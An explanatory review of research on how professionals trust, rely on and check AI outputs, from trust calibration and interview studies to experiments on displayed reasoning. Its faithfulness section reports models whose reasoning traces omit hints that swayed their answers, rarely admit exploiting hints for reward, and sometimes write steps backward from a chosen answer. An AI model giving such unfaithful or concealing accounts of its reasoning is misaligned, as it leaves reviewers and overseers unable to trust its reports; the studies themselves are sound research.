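# How professionals trust and check AI outputs

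## What does checking an AI output involve?

Architects, doctors, lawyers, engineers and auditors increasingly work from AI-generated material, such as a summary of a building code or a proposed diagnosis. The AI system is often a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of data that answers in text. The professional who signs the work remains answerable for it, even when AI wrote the first draft. Somebody therefore has to check that the output is correct and suits the job before it goes into a drawing or a court filing.

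Professions organised this kind of checking long before AI. Frank Ng, a retired chief executive who co-writes a column in the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, described the usual arrangement in September 2026. A preparer produces the work and a reviewer examines it. If a figure looks odd, the reviewer can ask the preparer how they reached it and what evidence they used. Each is responsible for part of the result.

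Replacing the preparer with a model barely changes the workflow diagram, but the reviewer loses a good deal. The reviewer can still question the model, but the reply is more generated text, which may describe a plausible route to the figure without being a verifiable record of the route taken. The model also faces no consequences if the figure is wrong, so the reviewer is the only accountable person in the process. Ng concludes that reviewers must therefore examine the evidence and assumptions closely enough to make the judgment their own. US architectural licensing has a comparable requirement, called responsible control, that architects have authority over the work and the knowledge to direct it before they seal it.

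This is an opinion column, and it makes human preparers look a little better than they are. A junior engineer can also misremember how they got a number, or tidy up the story afterwards. But the junior usually leaves working papers and has a career to lose, and a reviewer can learn something when the junior hesitates. Language models give reviewers much less to go on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the models tend to write in the same fluent, confident manner whether or not the content is sound.

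### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on the system's output. Reliance is how the person acts on the output, by accepting, changing or rejecting it. People often don't distinguish the two in everyday speech, and neither does some of the research.

The standard account of how trust relates to reliance comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. In their account, a person forms beliefs about a machine from experience and from what others report. These beliefs shape the person's trust, which Lee and See treat as an attitude, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine. The person then acts on that intention if circumstances allow, but often they don't. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

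Someone who thinks poorly of a system may also have to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, other than trust, that people rely on a system. Earlier studies cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found people accepting AI advice despite reservations about its source. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less.

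Most later work also takes the idea of calibrated trust from Lee and See's review, although they credit the term to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

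Two other terms from the same review matter for professional work. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function. An architect with high specificity might trust a model to find the relevant clause of a building code but distrust its arithmetic on stair dimensions.

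### A worked example

Calibration describes trust in a system or one of its functions, but people check outputs one at a time, so checking needs separate terms. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Older work on automation calls roughly the same two failures misuse and disuse. Some researchers, including Ibrahim and colleagues, also count it as over-reliance when a person hands a system a task they should have kept. The narrower definition has the advantage that its cases can be counted.

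Suppose a professional receives 100 outputs from a tool, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and the under-reliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Of the 84 outputs the professional accepted, 8 were wrong, or 9.5%. A client would care most about the 9.5%, but whoever trains the professional should probably worry more about the 40%. If the same person, with the same habits, moved to a tool that was right 95 times in 100, only about 2% of the accepted work would be wrong, but they would still miss 40% of the errors.

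A survey of trust can't measure these percentages, because each depends on whether every output was right and whether the professional accepted it, and a questionnaire collects neither fact. A trust rating of six out of seven is a single figure for a general belief about the tool, and it may really reflect how much the person agrees with the tool's outputs. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 lay crowd workers a model's reasoning about moral scenarios, and self-reported trust correlated strongly with agreement with the model's verdict (0.82).

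Even perfectly calibrated trust does not prevent over-reliance. If a tool is right four times in five, a user may know this and still accept every output. Their over-reliance is then 100%, and a fifth of the work they accept is wrong.

The acceptance rate is no better a guide. Our professional accepted 84 outputs, close to the number that were right, but a colleague who accepted all 20 wrong outputs and 64 of the right ones would have the same acceptance rate, and nearly a quarter of the outputs they accepted would be wrong. For this reason, researchers often define over- and under-reliance by whether the AI's suggestion was correct. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that there is no agreed acceptance rate people should reach.

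The tally doesn't show what the professional would have done unaided. Some of the 8 wrong outputs may be cases where they would have made the same mistake alone, and some of the 76 right ones may only have confirmed what they already thought. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main ways of counting, each used in ten of them. One is the tally above. The other, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. It counts how often people gave up a wrong answer of their own for right advice, and how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice. This requires the experimenter to collect the person's own answer before showing the AI's, and 20 of the 22 experiments had a step like this. An office that wanted the same figures would have to make its staff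 write down their own answers first. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay users or crowd workers, so the measures are better developed than the evidence about professionals.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of examining the case oneself, is one possible cause of the 8 errors. It does no harm when the output happens to be right, and the tally then records an appropriate acceptance. The table therefore doesn't show how many of the 76 the professional examined. Ibrahim and colleagues also point to two other causes of over-reliance: interfaces that make acceptance effortless and organisations that treat an AI system as an authority. Both give staff the impression that checking is unnecessary.

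### Verification, validation and checkability

Checking an AI output properly involves verifying it against a source, rule, calculation or measurement, then validating it, which means judging whether it suits the purpose and the particular case. If a model proposes a corridor width, the architect verifies it by reading the clause in the building code and measuring the drawing. The architect then validates it by judging whether that width will work in a care home where staff push beds around corners, which the code may not settle.

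In a well-known failure of verification, lawyers submitted a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had invented. Ibrahim and colleagues use the incident to show that skilled professionals also over-rely on AI. Looking up the cases would have exposed the problem. Even if the cases had been real and said what the brief claimed, the lawyers would still have had to judge whether those cases helped their client.

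Checkability is how quickly and how reliably a competent person can find out whether an output is right. A few minutes with a legal database will settle whether a case exists, but someone still has to look, and the lawyers evidently didn't. A quick check isn't always conclusive. A programmer can run AI-written code in seconds and see that it works, but it may still contain a security hole. Checking a summary of a long contract can take much longer. To be sure that the summary has left out nothing important, the lawyer may have to read the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

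### What appears beside the answer

A reviewer with no human preparer to question will naturally look at whatever the software displays next to the answer. The software may display nothing, or it may display a reasoning trace, a reasoning summary or an after-the-fact explanation. These three are easy to confuse because they all read like a person explaining their thinking.

A reasoning trace is the text that a model produces before its answer; developers often call it the chain of thought. A few products return the whole trace. DeepSeek's documentation page *Thinking Mode* describes a field that contains the trace, separate from the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model that other companies can run themselves, can also return its raw trace, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, but the models that OpenAI hosts do not return theirs.

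Many commercial products offer a reasoning summary, a shortened account of the trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose the raw text and returns a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Google had earlier shown the raw text, and developers who used it for debugging objected when the company switched to summaries. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, a Google product manager replied that very few users of the consumer app read the thoughts.

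According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. Customers can get either a summary, written by a different model, or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. The response also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back unchanged in later turns. These rules apply to the developer interface. An engineer using a firm's design assistant sees only what the assistant's maker decides to pass on.

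An after-the-fact explanation is a justification that a model generates once the answer is fixed, regardless of how it reached that answer. The obvious case is the reply to "why did you recommend this?", which is the situation that worries Ng. Reasoning that appears before the answer on the page can also be written after the fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which reports on attempts to follow the computations inside Claude, describes a maths example in which the model started from the number that the calculation should reach and then worked out steps leading to it. Its displayed reasoning lacked what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which such reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Experimenters have directly tested the separate question of whether any of these displays helps people catch errors.

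### A record of the process, and evidence for the answer

The displayed text could serve as a record of how the system produced the answer or as evidence that the answer is right, and a professional may need either.

How a model reached its answer hardly matters as evidence that the answer is correct. An engineer who recalculates the load on a beam from the drawings learns whether the model's figure is right, even if the model reached it by a lucky guess. A trace of the model's reasoning may be perfectly faithful and yet record a bad argument. The trace can still be useful because it may point the engineer to a clause or assumption to check, but the evidence is then the clause itself.

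A trace is a less reliable record of the process than it appears, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Anthropic concedes that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. If a second model summarizes the trace, it may also leave something out. A firm can, however, reliably record which model and version it used, what the user asked, which documents the system retrieved, and who accepted the result and when.

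Such a record matters most where a fault doesn't show in the finished work. Ng compares the reviewer to a chef approving a finished dish, who can judge its taste but can't tell from tasting it where the ingredients came from or what the kitchen substituted. An engineering firm would have the same problem if it learned that a tool had been misreading one table in a design standard for three months. The firm could recalculate a single beam to check that it is safe, but it would need its records to find the other projects that used the same table.

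## How do professionals respond to AI suggestions that come without reasons?

Many AI tools give professionals a result, such as a circle on a scan, a score or a finished diagram, without explaining it. Researchers call a tool opaque when its user has no practical way to learn why it produced a particular result. Most of the evidence comes from small interview studies, plus one long field study in a hospital. The responses described range from refusing to use the tool to passing its results along unexamined. None of the evidence provides over- and under-reliance rates like those in the worked example above, because nobody recorded whether each output was right.

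### Refusing the tool

Architects were the bluntest about unexplained results. For *Decisions We Should Put in the Algorithm*, Pouliou, Palamas and Horvath (2024) interviewed eight practising architects between October and December 2023, for 25 to 40 minutes each. The architects had backgrounds in six European countries, and their workplaces ranged from one-person practices to one of the largest firms in the world. All eight said they did not trust AI tools. Most added that if they couldn't understand why a tool gave a certain result, they didn't see how it could support a design decision. One, who develops software for a large firm's design teams, said, "We cannot go to the client with a number and not explain this number."

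Yet seven of the eight had tried AI tools. They had used image generators to picture an idea, and language models for help with programming, academic writing or naming a company. The refusal seems to cover results that an architect would have to justify to somebody else, such as a building inspector. An architect can judge a generated image by looking at it, and a company name doesn't need that kind of justification.

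The architects had other reasons for refusing besides opacity. One who called the technology a black box also complained that it made a lot of errors. Another worked for a company that banned the tools, and Pouliou and colleagues link such bans to unsettled copyright questions. The interviews are nearly three years old, so the architects were describing tools several generations behind the current ones.

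Three of the ten requirements engineers interviewed for *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) had stopped using AI tools that convert written requirements into diagrams of how the parts of a system interact. The other seven still used them. Requirements engineers turn what customers and regulators demand into specifications that others can build from, and these ten worked in regulated, safety-critical industries such as aerospace, cars and medical devices. One of the three who quit said the tool had become an extra step that added no value.

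### Redoing the work by hand

Engineers who kept the tools treated the diagrams as rough drafts and checked them thoroughly. One team compared each AI-generated diagram with a reference diagram that engineers had drawn by hand from the existing system. Others went back through the written requirements or had designers and safety experts review the output together. Several used a traceability matrix, a table that links each diagram element to its requirement, to find requirements that the tool had dropped.

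All this took time. A telecoms engineer said that a design phase planned for two weeks took nearly six. An engineer in industrial automation said that double-checking the output took the team longer than doing the work manually would have. Both accounts are from memory, and people tend to remember the bad projects. But the errors that engineers described were worrying. One diagram left out interactions between a car's braking system and its central controller. In a medical device project, the tool had assumed a default delay before an alert was escalated.

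Shah and colleagues attribute the extra work to the missing explanations, as their interviewees did. Their data makes this less clear. All 142 interview excerpts they filed under "non-explainable outputs" fall under one of three narrower labels: missing elements, oversimplified behaviour and no error handling. These are faults in the content, and explaining them would not correct them. Explanations might have helped engineers find the faults sooner, and the engineers badly wanted links from each part of a diagram to the sentence that produced it. Some checking would remain even with explanations. The engineer from car manufacturing said that the team manually checks every diagram for compliance with standards such as ISO 26262, which covers functional safety in road vehicles.

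The same study reports that unexplained outputs reduced stakeholders' trust, but this evidence is second-hand because the researchers spoke only to engineers. An engineer in the energy sector said that the team doesn't show AI-generated diagrams to external stakeholders because it can't explain them properly, so those stakeholders had no chance to distrust them. The engineers had first-hand experience of disagreements within their own teams. When one colleague assumed that a diagram was correct and another questioned it, the tool offered nothing that would settle the argument, so they held another meeting. One engineer remarked that management loved getting diagrams in minutes, but that engineers are the ones who have to use them.

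### Probing the output

The best evidence of what professionals do, rather than what they tell interviewers, comes from a teaching hospital in the United States. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments that used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and assess bone age. Over ten months, the researchers spent more than 500 hours watching them work, took notes on over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. All three tools used neural networks, had high reported performance and gave no explanation of their results.

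In all three departments, the radiologists formed their own judgment before clicking to see the AI's result, which often disagreed with theirs. Click logs would have recorded AI use in every department, but only the lung radiologists regularly took the results into account in their final diagnosis. In the other two departments, radiologists either routinely ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

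A lung radiologist searches a CT scan, a stack of cross-sectional images of the chest, for nodules, which are small spots that may be cancerous. A single scan can contain hundreds of similar white spots that are normal tissue or bone. The AI tool draws a circle around each spot that it classifies as a nodule. When it circled something unexpected, the radiologist couldn't find out why, so they went back to the scan, zoomed in on the spot and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly is more likely to be a nodule. The radiologist also changed the contrast to help judge how dense the spot was, and checked earlier scans to see whether it had grown.

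When an AI tool circled three areas that one radiologist hadn't expected, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another radiologist looked into two circled areas and quickly dismissed them as bits of bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", though the radiologists were examining the scan rather than questioning the tool. They could do without the tool's reasons because the scan contained evidence for or against each circle.

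Lebovitz and colleagues point to the probing itself to explain why the other two departments did not do the same. They also noticed that CT scans, mammograms and X-rays allow different amounts of analysis. A radiologist with a stack of adjustable slices has more ways to test a surprising result than one with a flat image. Seniority and attitude don't explain the difference, because senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways and all held similar views about adopting AI. Fear of looking replaceable might make any doctor reluctant to follow a machine, so it doesn't obviously explain why lung specialists were less reluctant than their colleagues.

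The lung radiologists also had a reason to want help. Nodules can hide behind ribs, and one radiologist told students that about a tenth of missed cancers had been visible from only one view. The radiologists thought the tool was good at what they were bad at, and they were willing to spend extra minutes on it despite a heavy workload. The study covered only three departments, so it can't show how much each of these factors mattered. It also can't show whether patients benefited, because the researchers recorded when radiologists changed their minds but didn't establish whether they were right to.

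Students can learn a simpler version of this. Park and Jo, in *Shaping Human-Driven Validation in AI-Integrated Design Education*, followed 61 third-year interior architecture students at an American university who used language models to help draft a programme for an office (a list of rooms, their sizes and which should be next to each other). The researchers read 1,081 written reflections, compared nine AI drafts with the students' revised plans, and sorted the students' decisions into keep, revise and reject. Students kept broad themes such as flexibility and well-being. They revised a managing partner's office from 20 by 20 feet to 15 by 15, a little over half the area. They rejected arrangements that conflicted with accessibility or fire-safety rules. Some drafts had no IT closets or storage for legal documents, and the students had to notice those gaps themselves.

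The three categories are the researchers' own, and Park and Jo don't report how many suggestions fell into each. The course also encouraged students to question the AI, so the results don't show what they would have done without prompting. The examples do suggest that it is easier to challenge a suggestion with a dimension or a rule attached. Nobody can measure "flexibility", and it is hard to see what would have led a student to reject it. (The paper also covers ten architecture students, but they had a different task, comparing building shapes by simulated daylight, sun and wind.)

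### Letting the stakes decide

Most people don't have time to probe every output, so some professionals decide how closely to look based on what could go wrong. Software architects, who decide how to divide a program into parts and how those parts communicate, described this most explicitly in a 90-minute discussion. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) held the discussion with 22 participants at a conference in Germany in July 2026 and reported it in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* Of the 18 participants who returned a questionnaire, 12 were academics, and the median experience in software architecture was five years.

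Participants mostly thought of the model as a junior colleague or a subcontractor. One reported analysing the model's proposal as if a colleague had suggested it, and another compared it to outsourced software. The comparison is useful because software teams already know how to review a newcomer's work, but, as with Ng's preparer, it does not hold for accountability. Participants seemed well aware of this and insisted that a person must always be accountable, although some doubted that one person could credibly answer for a huge system that AI mostly runs.

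How much participants checked a suggestion depended on what the group called criticality, which combines how uncertain a decision is with how hard it would be to change later. One participant would accept a proposal without fully understanding it if its "blast radius", the damage it could do if it went wrong, was limited. Another grew more nervous the closer a change came to a live system with ten million users. By this rule, a script that reformats a weekly report would need little scrutiny because someone can rewrite it in an afternoon, while a decision about how to store customer records would need a lot. Participants said they run experiments for consequential decisions. The group strongly agreed on the principle, though some people still wanted to understand every decision fully.

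Participants relied mainly on checks that software teams already used, such as automated tests that run whenever the code changes and analysis programs that flag suspicious code. One participant said that this process and the level of distrust were the same now that AI makes the mistakes. Some also asked one model to review another's work. They argued that if a component is well isolated, an architect can measure its behavior from the outside and doesn't need to know what is inside. This suits software because repeating a test takes almost no effort, though tests only cover what somebody thought to check.

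The participants also worried about losing their understanding of their own systems. One called this "cognitive debt", after technical debt, the future work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. Van Heesch and colleagues suggest that one cause is "fly-by approval". When an AI agent keeps asking for confirmation, people start approving its requests the way they dismiss cookie banners.

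If that is right, it is a problem for the whole approach, because an architect can't judge that a mistake would do little damage without knowing what else depends on the component, and that is the kind of knowledge architects lose through cognitive debt. Another participant described a loss that no test would detect. When the AI supplies a design that works, the architect never looks into the subject and never learns that a better design existed.

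The participants said all of this in a group of their peers, at a conference that attracts people who like to reflect on their methods. Nobody watched them work, so it is unclear whether they really do look harder at risky decisions when they are busy.

### Accepting without a check

Few people will tell a researcher that they approve things without looking. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest account. It draws on interviews in September and October 2024 with 12 professional graphic designers at a Japanese online advertising company. The company requires its designers to use a tool that the researchers call AdScoreAI, which predicts how well an advertisement will perform and returns a single score without reasons. A new design normally has to outscore the project's best-performing current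 advertisement before the designer can submit it. Designers finish about nine designs a day, and usually no other designer reviews them.

Some designers were glad to defer to the AI's score. One said that knowing the AI had chosen a design gave them confidence in it. Another said that when the sales team asks why a design uses a certain image, it is enough to answer, "Because it has a winning score." This second designer distrusted the tool most, and had given up on it after a picture of the Earth exploding scored highly in a project aimed at women, but still had to reach the required score and still used it to justify the work to sales.

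The designers checked how their work looked, and several regarded visual quality as their own responsibility. But they couldn't check the prediction, because they found out whether an advertisement attracted customers only after it had run. Time pressure also discouraged further thought. One designer said lack of time was the real reason for accepting any score above the threshold.

The rule also led them to spend time on small adjustments to push a design over the threshold, which ten of the 12 resented. One admitted to using "non-essential strategies" to get there when time was short. This effort went into meeting the threshold rather than checking whether the tool was right.

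The architect quoted earlier could not take an unexplained number to a client, but people at the advertising company treated one as an explanation in itself. Part of the difference is probably in the consequences of a mistake, since a company can replace a weak advertisement far more easily than a weak building. Three of the four researchers work for the company that built AdScoreAI, and a manager selected the interviewees, so the findings may be biased. It is mildly reassuring that the designers still complained freely.

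### Do missing reasons lower trust?

Professionals often say that they want reasons for AI suggestions. Before building an AI tool that critiques screen designs, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*CritiqueCrew*, 2026) interviewed 15 people who work on digital products. They report mainly on six designers, three product managers and three engineers. One designer said that an AI system earns trust by justifying its recommendations, and Chen and colleagues conclude that users are unlikely to accept an opaque one. Another designer emphasized reliability, saying that a system loses credibility at once when it misreads a request or produces something irrelevant. Both were answering questions about an ideal tool that did not yet exist. The advertising company, by contrast, has used its opaque tool for more than four years, although use of the tool was mandatory.

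In the advertising study, missing reasons can't explain why trust in AdScoreAI varied between designers and changed over time, because the tool never gave reasons to any of the 12. The designers mostly attributed their trust to the tool's track record. One trusted it more when a high-scoring advertisement did well and less when one did badly. Another initially believed that a higher score meant better performance, but after seeing the actual results now aims only to clear the threshold. A third gained trust when borrowing elements from the best-performing advertisement raised the score.

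The hospital study found a similar pattern. All three tools were opaque, and only one department regularly used the results. Even in that department, a lung radiologist asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when the doctor is still responsible. Her department still took the tool's results seriously because its radiologists could test them.

Reasons may still matter. Their absence may have lowered everyone's trust in AdScoreAI by a similar amount, which these interviews could not reveal. Several designers did want reasons, and the one who distrusted the tool most found it very stressful to have work rejected without knowing what was wrong. Isolating the effect of reasons would require giving comparable people the same tool with and without them. None of these studies did that, but controlled experiments have, mostly with lay participants.

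It seems that a track record, or the ability to test an output, can substitute for reasons, but each has requirements. A track record builds up only if results arrive fairly soon and somebody looks at them. Advertising designers routinely follow how their work performs, whereas an architect with an unexplained estimate of a building's energy use may wait years to learn whether it was right. A track record also applies only to a particular version of a tool. In the United States, a clinical AI system can't change after approval unless regulators approve an update, so a radiologist's experience of it stays relevant. The advertising company's model is retrained regularly, so last year's experience may be a poor guide to this year's scores.

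Testing an output requires independent evidence and the time to examine it. The lung radiologists had the scan, and the software architects had their automated tests. The requirements engineers had the written requirements, but comparing a diagram with them could take weeks. People who can't easily test an output, and won't soon see how it turns out, have little besides an explanation to judge it by. That may be why architects and requirements engineers complained so much about not getting one. But they may not need reasons for every result. The architect who wouldn't take an unexplained number to a client was willing to base decisions on an algorithm if the scientific method behind it was known.

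Professionals also want reasons for purposes that have little to do with their own trust. The energy engineer's team needed reasons to give outsiders, and would have needed them even if every diagram had been correct. The advertising designer who strongly disliked AdScoreAI also complained that working with a tool that only accepts or rejects gave no sense of growing as a designer, a problem that would remain even if the tool predicted scores perfectly.

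## Does showing a model's reasoning help people catch its errors?

The architects and requirements engineers who objected to unexplained results assumed that reasons would help them judge an output. In five user studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers showed people AI-generated reasoning and measured how well they judged the reasoning or the answer it led to. The participants were online workers, volunteers and people who signed up in university classes. None of the studies tested licensed professionals at their own work. The results at first seem to contradict each other.

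The user studies mostly don't address whether the reasoning shown to users is the reasoning that produced the answer. If it isn't, a careful reader could find nothing wrong with it and still accept a wrong answer, because the cause of the error doesn't appear in the text.

### Is it the reasoning that produced the answer?

Researchers can only partly follow a model's internal calculations, so they usually test faithfulness indirectly. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the trace has left out something that helped determine the answer.

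*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, applied this test to two models with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extends the test to other models. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

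Both of those models date from early 2025. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

These percentages are rough because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young compared three automated ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints that cited an expert's opinion, agreement between methods in one comparison was barely better than chance. So the gap between the newer DeepSeek model's score and R1's 39% in the Anthropic paper may partly reflect different graders. A high score is also limited evidence of faithfulness, since the test can detect only the one planted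 influence.

Two of the hint types resemble ordinary office use. One gave the model an earlier answer to stay consistent with, and traces acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time. Another attributed an answer to an authority such as a professor, and traces acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. An engineer who types "I think this beam needs a deeper section, can you check?" has unintentionally supplied a hint. If the model agrees because of the engineer's guess, its reasoning may still discuss only loads and spans.

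Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the same 12 models' traces with their answers in 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of cases, the trace contained words connected with the hint but the answer did not. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 93.0% of the traces contained such words, but none of its 819 answers did.

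This count relied on keywords, which included "professor" and "leaked" but also "source" and "consistent". A long trace could easily contain one of the more common words by chance, so part of the difference between traces and answers may come from length alone. The finding that about two-thirds of the answers gave the user no sign of the hint is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on what the traces contained.

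Some software shows people a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Neither of Young's papers tested these summaries, which might leave out the one sentence that mentions the user's guess.

None of these tests involved readers, so they can't show whether a trace, faithful or not, helps anyone catch a mistake.

### Reasoning compared with the answer alone

The most direct comparison is in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The researchers recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each participant was given eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, of which the AI had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged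 correctly whether the AI was right.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an after-the-fact explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or one with arguments for and against the answer.

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that participants accepted. It can be calculated from the recall and precision that Palod and colleagues report for each group. Recall is the share of right answers that participants accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the AI's answers were right, the over-reliance rate equals recall × (1/precision − 1). For the group that saw only the answer, that is 60.9% × (1/0.533 − 1), or about 53%. The last column below shows the paper's main measure, "false trust",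 which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Supporting explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% |

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call traces and supporting explanations "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The figures give some support to this for supporting explanations, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by about 5. They don't support it for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2. The paper also lists acceptance of wrong answers directly,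 in figures that differ slightly from those derived here. In that list, the trace group accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, and the group given no trace or explanation accepted 54.2%.

The group that saw only the answer did worst on the false-trust measure. The researchers suggest that these participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That is plausible, but it implies that the other groups got some help from what they read. The trace group and the group that saw arguments on both sides each judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for the group that saw only the answer. Guessing would have scored 50%, so no display made people good at judging answers.

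People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues compare this format to asking a conference reviewer for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, so that the person who decides has specific objections to weigh. They write that only this display led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but their figures show that the summary also did both, by smaller margins.

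Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between 53% and 47% amounts to six or seven judgments, which chance could easily produce. The increase of about 15 points in accepting right answers is harder to attribute to chance. The two-sided format still seems worth testing on more people. A model asked for objections will produce some even when the answer is correct, and the obvious danger was that these would make participants reject right answers more often, but they didn't.

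Participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated 83.0% of the supporting explanations positively, but only 56.5% of the traces. The supporting explanations were rated best even though they came from a different model, DeepSeek V3, and had no connection with how the AI had reached its answers.

When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace may have served as a warning. People would lose that warning if a model wrote tidier reasoning for its wrong answers.

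Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they couldn't judged 46.7% of answers correctly when shown only the answer and 58.9% when also shown a trace. Among those who said they knew the solution at once, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 63.6% with a trace. This second group was small because the study deliberately sought people who would struggle, so the drop may be noise. But these participants are the most like a professional checking familiar work, and their results don't show that traces helped.

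### Which errors readers miss

When people read a model's reasoning to look for mistakes, it matters which mistakes they can spot. Park and colleagues planted three types of error in otherwise clean passages of reasoning about moral scenarios. An omission dropped a premise or step that the conclusion needed. A contradiction made the passage conflict with itself. An invented detail added something that was not in the scenario's picture or description. Each of the 800 crowd workers in the study read one passage and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

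Participants flagged 69.0% of the passages with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean passages, so some of the 39.4% probably reflects general suspicion, and the share of people who noticed what was missing may be lower. The question also prompted participants to think about errors, a prompt that an engineer skimming an answer before a meeting wouldn't get.

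Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text itself, but to notice an omission they must already know what should be there. In the care-home example, a model could cite the right clause for the corridor and never mention the beds, and rereading its justification wouldn't reveal this. A checker needs something to compare the reasoning with, as the requirements engineers had for their diagrams.

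Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. If so, a few of the misses may have come from charitable reading more than carelessness. They can still do harm, because a reader who fills in a step automatically won't ask whether it is true.

People who missed an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7 and their trust at 3.12, nearly the same as people who had read clean passages (4.21 and 3.23). Those who spotted the error gave lower ratings of 3.30 and 1.99. In 27.5% of the omission cases, the participant missed the problem and reported high agreement or high trust, about twice the rate for contradictions or invented details.

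Omissions also seem to be the most common error in real output. Park and colleagues collected reasoning from six models on 200 scenarios and used another model, GPT-5.2, to label the errors. Omissions appeared in roughly 56% to 68% of the passages, depending on the model. These counts may be inaccurate because models are worst at detecting omissions, although two people reviewed a sample of the labels and reached 92% agreement.

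Asking another model to check the reasoning therefore doesn't solve the problem. The same six models caught 30% to 68% of the planted omissions and 70% to 94% of the planted contradictions. The wording of the request made a large difference. A general request to find errors turned up 31% of omissions. A request aimed specifically at omissions turned up 90%, but it also led to false alarms on half of the clean passages, which someone would then have to review.

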